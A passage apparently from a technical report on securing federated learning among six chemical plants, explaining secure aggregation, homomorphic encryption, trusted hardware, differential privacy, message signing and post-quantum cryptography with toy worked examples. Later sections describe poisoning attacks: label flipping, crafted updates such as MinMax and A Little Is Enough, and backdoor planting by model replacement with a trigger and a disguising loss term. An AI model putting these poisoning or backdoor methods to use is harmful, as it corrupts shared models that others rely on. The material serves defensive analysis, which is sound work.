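| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

In the last row the theorem still holds, but the "sum" is the one remaining plant's update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presented an earlier version of the protocol that had no signed list. That version needed a threshold of two thirds of the participants against a server that lies about dropouts, and four fifths if the server can also read some participants' memory.

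All of this depends on authentic keys. Without them, a dishonest server could impersonate plants B, C, D, E and F to plant A, collect every share A sends and unmask A's update. Phones have no good way of checking one another's keys, and in 2016 Bonawitz and colleagues accepted that risk for the opening exchange. The six firms, however, can exchange signing keys when they sign their contract.

The proof also assumes that nobody can compute the Diffie–Hellman secret from the public keys. The joint statement of 5 December by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reports weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but names no scheme. The 2017 prototype agreed its keys on P-256, a widely used 256-bit elliptic curve. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst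 (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident about what the advisory implies, since the choices it permits were already in the agency's older guidance. If Valsorda is right, the plants should also worry about past rounds, because a server that kept all the public keys, masked updates and encrypted shares it handled could later unmask the updates.

### Adding up encrypted numbers

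With *homomorphic encryption*, the plants send encrypted updates, and the server adds them to get an encryption of the sum. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (Emmaka and Tran, 2025) describes the arithmetic of CKKS, a popular scheme that works with polynomials with thousands of coefficients. Single numbers modulo 1,000 can illustrate the principle, although they give no security.

The secret key is a small number $s$, here 3. The public key consists of a random $a$, here 417, and $b = -sa + e$, where $e$ is a small random error. With $e = 1$, $b$ is 750. To encrypt $m$, a plant draws small random numbers $v$, $e_0$ and $e_1$ and computes

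$$c_0 = vb + m + e_0, \qquad c_1 = va + e_1$$

Whoever knows $s$ decrypts with

$$c_0 + c_1 s = m + (ve + e_0 + e_1 s)$$

and obtains $m$ plus a small error. The plants first multiply their updates by 20, so that the error does not swamp them.

| Plant | Update | $m$ | $v, e_0, e_1$ | $c_0$ | $c_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 80 | 2, 1, 0 | 581 | 834 |
| B | 7 | 140 | 1, −2, 1 | 888 | 418 |
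| C | 2 | 40 | 3, 0, −1 | 290 | 250 |
| Sum | 13 | 260 | | 759 | 502 |

The server adds the two right-hand columns. Decrypting the result gives 759 + 502 × 3, which is 265 modulo 1,000. Dividing by 20 gives 13.25, close to the true value of 13. CKKS is an approximate scheme, and small errors like this do not harm a model.

Security depends on how hard it is to tell the pair $(a, b)$ from two random numbers, a problem called Ring-LWE in its full polynomial form. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that attacks some versions of this problem. The current post-quantum standards rest on related problems. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group judged that the algorithm needs vastly more computation to attack those standards than older attacks do, and that the older attacks are themselves far from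 feasible. Anthropic found no faster attack for ordinary computers.

### Who holds the key

The protection depends on who holds $s$, which the scheme for three chemical plants left open. If the server holds it, the encryption protects the parameters only in transit.

The alternative is to give one key to all the plants and none to the server. The server adds numbers it cannot read and returns the encrypted sum, which every plant decrypts. But if a single plant shares the key with the server, the server can read every plant's numbers. Given the key $s = 3$, the server computes 581 + 834 × 3, gets 83 and knows that plant A sent about 4. It can do the same for B and C, and for every past round whose messages it stored. An intruder who steals the key from the worst-defended plant is as dangerous as an insider who leaks it. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine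 Learning* (2022) notes that one such scheme gains speed by having every participant hold the key, but gives up the privacy of each participant's gradient.

Threshold keys remove this single point of failure because each plant holds only a share of $s$ and nobody holds $s$ itself. Suppose the shares are 215 for A, 640 for B and 148 for C, which add up to 3 modulo 1,000. To decrypt the sum, each plant multiplies the public value 502 by its share, which gives 930, 280 and 296 modulo 1,000. The server adds these to 759 and gets 265, as before. Here all three plants must cooperate. With Shamir's method, they can instead choose a threshold $t$, and any $t$ plants can then decrypt the sum while the others are offline.

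The plants must check which encrypted value they help decrypt, because shares computed for A's message instead of for the sum would reveal A's update. A similar problem arises when each plant encrypts under its own key. Emmaka and Tran note that if a plant sends its encrypted update together with the share that decrypts it, the server can combine the two and recover the update. Their protocol hides the shares behind pairwise masks like those of Bonawitz and colleagues.

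| Who holds the key | Who can read a single plant's update |
|---|---|
| The server | The server |
| All plants, one common key | The server with any one plant |
| A separate key manager | The server with the key manager |
| Threshold key, $t$ shares needed | The server with $t$ plants |
| Each plant, its own key | The server with all the other plants, by subtraction |

The fourth row shows a tradeoff that the masking protocol also has. A low threshold lets the round finish when plants are missing, but it also lets a smaller group of colluding plants decrypt everything. For six plants, a threshold of four or five seems sensible, since a common key saves only some computing and a round of messages.

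### How a decrypted result can reveal the key

Li and Micciancio showed in 2021, in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, that CKKS, an approximate scheme, can reveal its secret key when the key's holders share decrypted results. They carried out the attack on several open-source libraries.

The example above is enough to see why. Suppose that the plants decrypt the sum and send the result, 265, back to the server so that it can store the shared model. The server already has 759 and 502, so it knows that

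$$759 + 502\,s = 265 \pmod{1000}$$

The only solutions are 3 and 503, and secret keys are small, so $s$ is 3. The server has followed the protocol throughout, yet it can now read every update it has received. The leak comes from the error in the result. The exact answer, 260, depends only on the updates, but the five extra units also depend on the key.

The key's holders can prevent this by adding fresh random noise, considerably larger than the error that the scheme itself produces, before they release anything. If they send 274, the server's equation is wrong by an unknown amount, and at realistic sizes solving it is as hard as breaking the public key. The noise reduces precision a little, unless larger encrypted messages are used to make up for it. Threshold schemes need the same precaution for each share, because a server that sees 930 and knows 502 can otherwise solve for A's share in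 the same way.

Plants are not exposed to this attack as long as they keep the key and the decrypted model to themselves. Attaching a few decrypted parameters to a support ticket could be enough to make the attack possible.

### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment*, or trusted hardware, is a part of a processor that runs code in encrypted memory which the computer's owner and operating system cannot read. The plants encrypt their updates for this protected area, where the code decrypts and averages them and releases only the average. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Intel's widely used version, SGX. Before a plant sends anything, the processor gives it a signed statement containing a hash, a short fingerprint of the code it has loaded. The plant then compares this fingerprint with that of the program the six firms agreed on, a check called remote attestation.

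Unlike masking, an enclave computes on readable numbers, so the code can take a median or run Krum as easily as an average, and nobody has to manage secret shares. However, users have to trust the manufacturer, whose design must keep the operator out and whose signature certifies the program's fingerprint. They also have to trust the program itself, so somebody has to read its code.

The operator controls which messages reach the processor and when, even if the processor works as designed. The operator can hold back messages so that the code processes only one plant's update and outputs it as the average. Wu and colleagues suggest that systems which start averaging after a set time, however many updates have arrived, are vulnerable to this. The operator can also restart the program from an older saved state, because stored data that was valid an hour ago still passes the processor's checks.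 The operator could then run the same round twice, leaving out one plant the second time, and subtract the two sums to get that plant's update. If the sum is 13 with plants A, B and C, and 6 without B, then B sent 7.

Krum reveals more because it outputs one plant's entire update. The operator can repeat the round, leaving out a different plant each time, and when the output changes, it knows whose update it saw. Wu and colleagues counter these attacks by spreading the work over several protected servers that keep a shared record of each step. Code that refuses to run with fewer than, say, five plants would stop the crudest of these attacks.

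### What the sum still shows

Even if a protocol hides the individual updates perfectly, the server or the plants still learn their sum. In 2016 Bonawitz and colleagues described this for phones, where the server learns from the sum of many updates that one or more people typed a certain word, but not who typed it. Identifying the source is hard among ten thousand phones, but with six plants, a competitor who sees that the shared model has learned about a rare type of seal may know which firm uses it.

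The sum can also reveal complete records. If each plant reports a single gradient, the sum is the gradient of one larger batch, so the division from the previous section still recovers, up to rounding, any record that alone activates a neuron. The record counts by which the plants multiplied their updates cancel in the division. Masking hides which plant the record came from, but an unusual operating temperature may still identify the plant.

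Because colluding plants can subtract their own contributions from the sum, every method needs at least two plants outside the conspiracy.

Sums from several rounds together reveal more than a single sum. Suppose all three plants take part in one round and the server obtains the sum 13. In the next round B is offline for maintenance, A sends 5 and C sends 2, so the server obtains 7. Assuming that A's and C's updates changed little, the server can subtract the sums to estimate B's first-round update as 6, when it was actually 7. Late in training, updates change slowly from round to round, so the estimate improves, and the server can average estimates over several absences. This is consistent with the security proof, which guarantees only that a single run of the protocol reveals nothing beyond its sum.

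The six firms could prevent this by training only when all six plants are present. They would have to set the threshold to six and cancel the round whenever a plant is down, which goes against industry's habit of putting availability first. For a model that learns to predict pump failures over weeks, losing a night of training seems minor. A milder version uses fixed groups and leaves out the absent plant's whole group, but six plants can form at most two groups of three.

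### Differential privacy and its price for six plants

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any result can depend on one contributor. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure, such as averaging with noise, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of inputs that differ only in that one plant is missing from $D'$. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results and every such pair, taken in either order,

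$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, plant F's participation makes any result at most about 1.65 times as likely, apart from a small probability $\delta$ that the limit fails. Anyone who studies the shared model is therefore nearly as uncertain about F as if it had not taken part, whatever else they know and however they analyse the result.

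The standard way to achieve it has two steps. *Clipping* shrinks any update whose length exceeds a limit $C$ until it has length $C$, so that no plant can move the sum by more than that. Then somebody adds normally distributed noise to the sum of each parameter. For $\varepsilon$ below 1, a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough.

The number of participants does not appear in this formula because the noise has to hide one participant's update, whose maximum size is the same however many take part. But averaging divides the noise by the number of participants. Take $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\delta$ of one in ten million and $C = 0.1$ for the vibration parameter of the pump model, with equal weights. The noise on the sum then has a standard deviation of 1.14. For a million phones, that is about 0.000001 on the average, which is negligible. For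 the six plants, it is 0.19. Clipping reduces F's update from +0.40 to +0.10 and leaves an honest average of +0.027, so the noise is seven times as large as that average. This amount of noise covers only one round. Over 100 rounds, the same total guarantee requires roughly ten times as much noise in each.

Six plants can get a weaker guarantee with much less noise if each clips the gradient of every record and protects single records instead of the whole plant. One record among plant A's 4,000 moves the average gradient by at most 0.1/4,000, and noise of 0.0003 hides it. This may well be the right choice where the records describe people. But a competitor may want to know how many hours a week plant A runs its pumps, and noise that hides one record does not hide a pattern that thousands of records share.

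Whoever adds the noise could also leave it out. If the server adds it, the plants must trust the server with the exact sum. With masking, each of the six plants can add noise with a sixth of the required variance to its own update before masking it, so the sum carries the full amount. A colluding plant can tell the server its share of the noise, which the server could then subtract, so cautious plants add somewhat more than a sixth.

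### The shared model

With masking, the server ends up with the sum in readable form, and therefore with the new shared model. A keyboard maker that runs its own server wants this, but the six pump operators may not want to give the model to the software company that owns their server.

Homomorphic encryption can hide the model from the server if the plants do the decrypting. The server adds encrypted values that it cannot read and returns the encrypted result. In schemes where the server collects the decryption shares and completes the decryption, it sees the model. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) also hides the model from the server, with less overhead. It builds on double masking, but the server computes only an intermediate result and the plants finish the calculation. No method keeps the model from a server that colludes with even one plant, because every plant holds a copy.

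A server that adds up updates it cannot read can also return a wrong total, and the method of Liao and colleagues lets the participants check it. Suppose the updates of A, B and C for two parameters are (4, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 0), so the true sum is (13, 3). After the server has committed to a result, the participants derive a random vector from a hash of that result, say (3, 5). Each participant takes the dot product of its update and this vector, which gives 17, 31 and 6, and they exchange these numbers in masked form. The numbers add up to 54, and the true sum also gives 3 × 13 + 5 × 3 = 54. If the server had returned (13, 4), the result would have been 59 and the check would have failed. The server cannot prepare a false result that passes, because the random vector depends on the result it returns.

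The check confirms that the server added correctly, assuming that participants do not submit false numbers to help the server. Liao and colleagues leave false updates out of their scope.

### False updates

Suppose that plant B wants to spoil the model and sends 57 instead of 7. Its masked message, without the individual mask, is 38 instead of 88. Both look like random numbers, so the server can't tell which is honest, and the sum comes out as 63. Homomorphic encryption also hides the tampered value. *SAFELearning* (2021) observes that because secure aggregation hides the local models, an attacker can submit any parameters it likes, and that the server often has no test data to detect this.

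Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof for misbehaving participants covers only privacy. A malicious participant can distort the result by sending values outside the agreed range, or send malformed shares that make the others abort, so that the server learns no sum at all. They expected an operator to recognise an absurd total and repeat the round with other participants, but a federation of six plants has no others. They did not expect the operator to notice a participant who merely doubles its true values.

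The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all compare individual updates, which masking hides. Unless the six firms use trusted hardware for the comparison, they must choose between letting the server look for a saboteur and keeping their data hidden from it. *Zero-knowledge proofs* offer a partial solution. They show that a hidden number has a certain property without revealing the number, so each plant could prove that its update lies within an agreed range. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues estimated that one such proof would use more resources than the entire protocol.

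A range proof would limit sabotage but not prevent it. In the earlier example with five honest updates of about 1.0, an agreed range of −2 to 2 would rule out the attacker's −17, but the attacker could still send −2 and lower the average from 1.0 to 0.5.

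## Experiments on tampering in transit

Masking and homomorphic encryption hide updates from the server, but they do not by themselves stop an outsider from changing those updates in transit. In the masking example, plant A sent 93. An outsider who knows none of the masks can add 10 to that message, modulo 100, and raise the unmasked sum from 13 to 23. Homomorphic encryption has the same weakness, because anyone can add a number to an encrypted value. The server therefore needs a separate check that each message arrived as the plant sent it.

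The most detailed industrial study of such checks is Castiglione and colleagues' work on their three-level scheme, PQ-FLCom. They assume an outside attacker on the network who has none of the participants' private keys and cannot interfere with training inside the plants.

### What altered updates do to the model

The researchers simulated their federations in Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning. In the first test, ten participants held equal shares of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. In each of 30 rounds, five of them, drawn at random, trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network. The second test spread Tiny ImageNet, with 100,000 photographs in 200 categories, unevenly over 50, 75 or 100 participants, who trained the larger ResNet50 for 200 rounds. Results were similar for all three sizes, so the paper gives figures for 75 participants.

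Participants sent their whole local models. The simulated attacker added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every parameter, either in all the models or in a random 30% of them each round.

| Mean accuracy | No attack | Noise in 30% of updates | Noise in all updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 participants | 93.1% | 60.6% | 27.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 75 participants | 75% | 16% | 0.77% |

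Random guessing would score 10% on the first dataset and 0.5% on the second. The 75% may be a final value rather than a mean, since the paper states that the model needed all 200 rounds to reach it.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 does so much damage because many parameters in such networks are smaller than that. Averaging helps only a little, because if two of five models carry the noise, the average still has noise with a standard deviation of 0.028, and the attacker adds more in the next round.

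A second attack on Tiny ImageNet multiplied the parameters of 30% of the models by −5. If all models count equally, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 times what it would be without tampering, so the shared model's parameters change sign. After 100 rounds its accuracy was 0.31%. When the server checked signatures and discarded models that failed, the shared model reached 74.65% under the same attack, about the same as with no attacker.

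Both attacks are crude, and an operator who tested the model would notice them at once. The tampering took place inside the server's averaging code, not on a network. The experiment therefore measures how averaging responds to false values, but not how hard it is to intercept the connection between a plant and its server.

### How the server notices a change

A *digital signature* uses a private key, which the plant keeps, and a matching public key, which it gives to the server. The plant first computes a hash of its update, which changes unpredictably if even one bit of the update changes. RSA, an older scheme, shows the rest in small numbers. Let the public key be the pair 3 and 33, the private key 7 and the hash 5. The plant computes

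$$5^7 \bmod 33 = 14$$

and sends 14 along with its update. The server computes $14^3 \bmod 33$, which is 5, and hashes the update it received. If someone has altered the update, the hash comes out as, say, 8. The two numbers differ and the server drops the update. An attacker would need $8^7 \bmod 33$ to make the altered version pass, and for that it needs the private key. Here anyone could work out the key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, so real RSA keys use numbers with more than 600 digits. PQ-FLCom signs with ML-DSA-87, which relies on lattice problems related to those behind homomorphic encryption.

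A signature leaves the update readable, so PQ-FLCom's highest level also encrypts it. Encryption alone would not protect against tampering. Many ciphers combine the message with a secret stream of random-looking bits, so flipping one encrypted bit flips the same bit after decryption. The first bit of a decimal number in a computer's memory is usually its sign, so an attacker could turn +0.04 into −0.04 without being able to read either number.

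*Authenticated encryption* lets the receiver detect tampering. The sender computes a tag from the secret key and the entire encrypted message, and the receiver recomputes it and discards the message if the two tags differ. PQ-FLCom uses AES-256-GCM, a standard form of authenticated encryption. To share a secret key with the server, the participant uses ML-KEM-512 and the server's public key to generate a fresh key and an encrypted copy that only the server can decrypt.

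These checks reject an update with one altered bit as surely as a reversed model. They would also reject a subtle backdoor inserted in transit, although the experiments did not include one. Since rejection follows from the design, the result of 74.65% mainly confirms that the code works. If the attacker alters every update, none of them enters the model, but the server has nothing to average and training stops. The published procedure has no rule for this case, and the obvious choice would be to keep the previous model and raise an alarm.

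A participant that signs a false update of its own passes every check.

### Keys, old messages and the return trip

In PQ-FLCom's published procedure, each participant sends its public key along with its update, and the server checks the signature with that key. The check does not establish who sent the update, because an attacker can pass it by signing a false update with its own private key and attaching the matching public key.

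Castiglione and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the server already has the genuine keys. The server could get them from a certificate authority, or it could accept the first key each participant presents and reject any other key afterwards. The second method fails if the attacker intercepts the first connection. The published procedure never compares the attached key with a registered one, so anyone who implements it has to add that check. The six pump operators can exchange keys when they sign their contract, but they would also need a way to cancel the key of a stolen or replaced computer.

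The signature covers only the model, so it never expires. Suppose the vibration parameter has risen from 0.50 to 0.90 over many rounds, and an attacker replaces plant A's latest message with the one A signed in the first round, when A's value was 0.54. The old signature is still valid. Because A has a weight of 0.40 and the other plants are at 0.90, the average drops to 0.76. Encryption does not prevent this, because the attacker can resend the old encrypted message unchanged.

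This is a *replay* attack, and the remedy is to sign the round number with the update. Castiglione and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) also requires a session identifier, because otherwise a message from round 12 of one training run could be accepted in round 12 of the next. In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025), the server sends out a fresh random number each round and accepts only reports that contain it.

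A dishonest server can also use replay to get around secure aggregation, as *EncCluster* (2024) describes. In the example with updates of 4, 7 and 2, the server combines the old messages from A and C with B's new one. If the sum rises from 13 to 15, the server learns that B's update has grown by 2. *EncCluster* prevents this by tying the encryption of each update to its round.

The shared model also needs protection when the server sends it back to the participants. In PQ-FLCom's printed procedure, the server broadcasts the new model without a signature or encryption. The overhead estimates include a signature by the server, but the timings don't include a check by the participants. If a factory built the system exactly as printed, an outsider could copy the model, or alter the broadcast and affect every plant at once.

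### Blocking messages and watching traffic

Signatures and encryption do not guarantee that an update reaches the server. An attacker can cut the line, or flip one bit of an update so that the server discards it. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) simulates an attacker that blocks selected participants on encrypted links. In one test, 60 participants trained a model to sort texts into 14 categories, with ten taking part per round, and only 15 of them held texts from the category under attack. The attacker could not read updates, but it saw who took part and, as an ordinary participant, received each new shared model. For 30 rounds it recorded who was present when the model improved on the chosen category, and then it blocked the five most likely contributors.

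After 200 rounds the model recognised 6% of that category, compared with 53% without the attack. Blocking five participants at random had no effect. Across the tests with encrypted links, overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average, so an operator who monitored only overall accuracy would probably have missed the attack.

In a federation of six, every plant takes part in every round, so an attacker cannot compare rounds in this way unless it blocks the plants in turn. The attacker may not need this comparison, because if only plant F pumps a thick fluid, blocking F is enough to keep the model from learning about that fluid. The missing message is easy to notice, though, because the server expects six. Severi and colleagues' defence, which selects useful participants more often, does not help when all six already take part.

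Encryption also leaves the size and timing of messages visible. Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, recorded encrypted Wi-Fi traffic from three computers training models together. From five minutes of traffic or less, their classifier identified the type of neural network with an F1 score above 98% when all the candidate types were known in advance, and up to 91% when they were not. This reveals no process data, but an attacker usually needs to know the model type to build a false update or reconstruct records.

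### Ordinary TLS and mutual authentication

PQ-FLCom's experiments compare protected links with a completely open one, but most firms would start from TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. When a plant connects, the server proves its identity with a certificate, the two sides agree on fresh keys, and authenticated encryption protects everything that follows. TLS would have stopped both simulated attacks in transit. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) notes that an eavesdropper on a poorly protected link needs little more than packet-capture tools, and that TLS effectively stops passive interception.

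In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity. An outsider cannot alter plant A's messages but can open a separate connection and claim to be plant A. With *mutual TLS*, the plant must also present a certificate, which the server checks against its list of members.

| Protection | Outsider can read updates | Outsider can alter updates unnoticed | Outsider can pose as a plant | Relay between plant and server can alter updates |
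|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signatures with registered keys | Yes | No | Only by resending old updates | No |
| Ordinary TLS | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual TLS | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mutual TLS and signatures that cover the round | No | No | No | No |

The last column matters because TLS protects one connection at a time. If a plant's traffic passes through a gateway that ends the TLS connection and opens another, the gateway can read the updates. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) describes a platform with such a relay. Each site connects to it by mutual TLS and presents a key that is valid for one project run. The sites also encrypt their updates a second time so that the relay cannot read them. The combined model travels back under TLS alone because a second layer of encryption would require a separate message for each site.

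Signed updates also let the six firms establish which plant signed which update if the pump model fails after a suspicious round. TLS leaves no such evidence after the connection ends.

### What the checks cost

Castiglione and colleagues timed the cryptography for a ResNet18 model on a fast laptop processor. Signing took 0.09 seconds per round, encryption 0.10, decryption 0.64 and signature verification 4.79. They attribute the verification time to converting the model into a string of bytes and hashing it, since the ML-DSA-87 check itself takes about a millisecond. But signing also requires converting and hashing the model, and it took only a fiftieth of the time, so the 4.79 seconds probably reflect slow code more than unavoidable computation. *iGRAIL* (2026), a system for healthcare, took 2.4 milliseconds to protect a message of about four megabytes and 2.5 to verify it. At that rate,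 a model the size of ResNet18, about 45 megabytes, would need under 30 milliseconds for each step. Even at 4.79 seconds each, verifying models from six plants would add only half a minute per round.

*A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) reports a larger slowdown from TLS. An encrypted pipeline doubled the running time, and 100 rounds on image benchmarks took 54 to 72 minutes. Encryption added about 20 seconds per round, which is acceptable for a plant that trains overnight.

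An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes long, compared with 71 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. Castiglione and colleagues calculated that the signatures, encrypted keys and public keys for ten participants and the server total 66 kilobytes per round, which takes 5.3 seconds to send over a slow link of 0.1 megabits per second. Sending the ResNet18 model over the same link would take an hour. They calculated these delays from message sizes and nominal speeds and did not measure a factory network, so the figures exclude the effects of lost packets and competing traffic.

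Signatures take up a larger share of each upload when the updates are small. A pump model with 10,000 parameters takes 40,000 bytes at full precision but only 1,250 if the plant compresses each parameter to one bit. The signature is then almost four times as large as the update. In *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks*, Salehi, Aras and colleagues (2026) simulated vehicles that sent signed updates over short-range radio. One-bit compression made the signed uploads 92.4% smaller and raised the average number of valid updates the server received per round from 19.6 to 26.5. Once the updates were that small, the size of the signature affected how reliably they arrived. Plants with weak wireless links may have the same problem, although pumps don't move out of range as vehicles can.

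### When post-quantum schemes matter

A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve schemes, while the post-quantum standards ML-DSA and ML-KEM are designed to resist one. For the pump operators, the key exchange is more urgent than the signatures, because a forged signature can only affect future rounds. As with masked updates, anyone who records the traffic today can read it once the key exchange is broken, and a chemical firm's process data may still be valuable in ten years. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a release in which the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

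Plant equipment is an exception because it stays in service for so long. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. This could include a controller that can check only one kind of signature and that the plant expects to keep for twenty years.

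The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December make the matter more urgent because they concern cryptography in use today. The companies said the findings do not affect the American post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum schemes by the middle of 2027. Matthew Prince, head of the network company Cloudflare, whom Tsai also quotes, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing. That would include many TLS connections between plants and their servers.

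PQ-FLCom combines the strongest version of ML-DSA with the weakest version of ML-KEM, even though ML-KEM protects the recorded traffic. After the recent quantum attack on related lattice problems, CIRG recommended using the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems in which operators can replace a scheme quickly. Switching to ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version, would add 800 bytes to each participant's message.

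## Experiments on tampering by participants

None of these checks stops a plant from signing a false update of its own. The damage an attacker can do depends on their access. Someone who can edit only the maintenance records can affect the update only through ordinary training, while someone who controls the training computer can send any update they like.

### False labels

In *label flipping*, a participant mislabels its training records, as when plant C marks failed pumps as healthy. Experiments with ten categories often change label $y$ to $9-y$, so that every handwritten 2 is labelled 7. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, also tried a version in which the attacker trains a model on correctly labelled records, then gives each record the label to which this model assigns the lowest probability.

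In experiments, a participant's update grew longer, and did more damage to a plain average, as the participant added relabelled records. A very long update is easy to spot, so a careful attacker relabels fewer records. Label flipping can then produce updates of ordinary size, according to *AntiFLipper* (2025), and a limit on length may miss them. If somebody audits the labels, the attacker can leave them correct and alter the readings slightly instead. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, consider this clean-label method unworkable when the participants' data differ.

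The damage also depends on whether other participants hold records of the same kind. The simulations behind *Federated Art Chase* (2026), an exercise in which people train a shared model on drawings, suggest that one mislabelling participant has little effect as long as honest participants contribute drawings of the same category. Relabelling most of a category's drawings should flip the model's label for that category within a few rounds. In the pump federation, the other five plants would outweigh plant C's false labels on ordinary bearing failures, but they could not outweigh false labels from plant F on failures in thick fluid, because only plant F has seen any.

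### Crafted updates

An attacker who controls the training computer can alter the update directly, without changing the training records. The crudest methods are random noise and negative multiples of the update, which Castiglione and colleagues also used. In a stronger attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the participant trains its copy of the model to increase the error on ordinary records, then searches for the multiple of the resulting update that does the most damage after the server applies its aggregation rule. Plain averaging does not limit the size of an update, so against it they multiplied the update by a huge constant such as $10^{20}$.

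Robust rules force the attacker to stay close to the honest updates. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of attacks and defences, describes several ways to do this. The MinMax attack sends an update that is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. With a single parameter and honest values from 0.9 to 1.1, the attacker could go no lower than 0.9.

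An attacker has much more room to tamper unnoticed when the model has many parameters. Suppose each honest update lies a distance $r$ from the average, in a direction unrelated to the others. Two honest updates are then about $\sqrt{r^2+r^2} \approx 1.4r$ apart. The attacker can also move a distance $r$ from the average, in the most harmful direction, and by either distance its update will look no more unusual than an honest one. The honest deviations largely cancel in the average, but the attacker's does not, and it can push in the same direction every round. The more the honest plants' data differ, the larger $r$ becomes.

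Another method, A Little Is Enough, shifts each parameter by $z$ standard deviations from the honest mean, where $z$ is small enough that some honest values lie even further out. These honest values, together with the attackers', should form a majority and pull the median. With $n$ participants, $f$ of them false, $z$ is the largest value for which

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f}$$

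where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. For 12 attackers among 50 participants, $z$ is about 0.34. For one attacker among six it is −0.25, and for two it is zero, so the recipe gives no harmful shift at all. A majority of six is four, and a lone attacker would need three of the five honest plants to lie beyond its own value. Small numbers therefore protect the pump operators against this method, though not against MinMax.

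### Backdoors

To plant a backdoor, a participant trains its copy of the model on ordinary records, which keep it accurate, and on records that contain a *trigger* and carry the label the attacker wants. In the pump example, the trigger is the ripple in the motor current and the label is "healthy". Averaging this copy with the other participants' copies weakens the backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues described the standard answer, *model replacement*, in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). The participant multiplies its update by the number of participants before sending it. This is the false update that sets a plain average, with the honest updates taken as zero because they are small late in training. One of six equally weighted plants multiplies by six, and plant A, with a weight of 0.40, by only 2.5. To disguise the update, the attacker adds a penalty to its training objective:

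$$L = \alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{ano}}$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ measures mistakes on both kinds of record, $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual the update would look to the server, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

Later attacks vary the trigger or the place where the backdoor is stored. An edge-case backdoor uses rare inputs that honest participants seldom have, so their training seldom corrects it. A distributed backdoor splits the trigger among several attackers, each of whom trains on one fragment. Neurotoxin mainly alters parameters that honest participants barely change, so that later rounds do not overwrite the backdoor.

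### From early alarms to a reassessment

Fang and colleagues, in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020), designed attacks that exploit the robust aggregation rules. In their attack on Krum, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, cooperating participants estimate which way each parameter will move and craft a model that moves the other way. They adjust the size of the step until Krum would select the crafted model. If Krum still does not select it, they add more crafted models as neighbours.

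Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that such experiments assumed far too many attackers. Many attack studies let the attacker control up to 25% of participants, which would mean 250 million phones for Google's keyboard. Shejwalkar's group considered 0.1% realistic for attacks that use false labels and 0.01% for attacks that send crafted updates, which require breaking into the device. In their simulations of large federations, the server selected 25 to 50 participants per round from populations of 1,000 to 34,000.

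On a photograph-recognition task, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy without an attack, 85.1% when 0.1% of participants used false labels, and 82.9% when 0.01% sent crafted updates. Limiting the length of each update kept the accuracy loss below one percentage point in most tests, even when 1% of participants were malicious. For handwriting recognition, the paper gives two different accuracy losses from crafted updates, ten points in the introduction and about two in the results.

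Random sampling explains much of the low measured damage. If 0.01% of phones are malicious and the server draws 50 per round, an attacker appears in about one round in 200. The way damage was measured also lowers it. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the highest accuracy the model reached during training, with and without the attack. If a huge false update ruins the model in round 200, its accuracy in round 199 still counts, so the result assumes an operator who notices the collapse and restores the earlier model.

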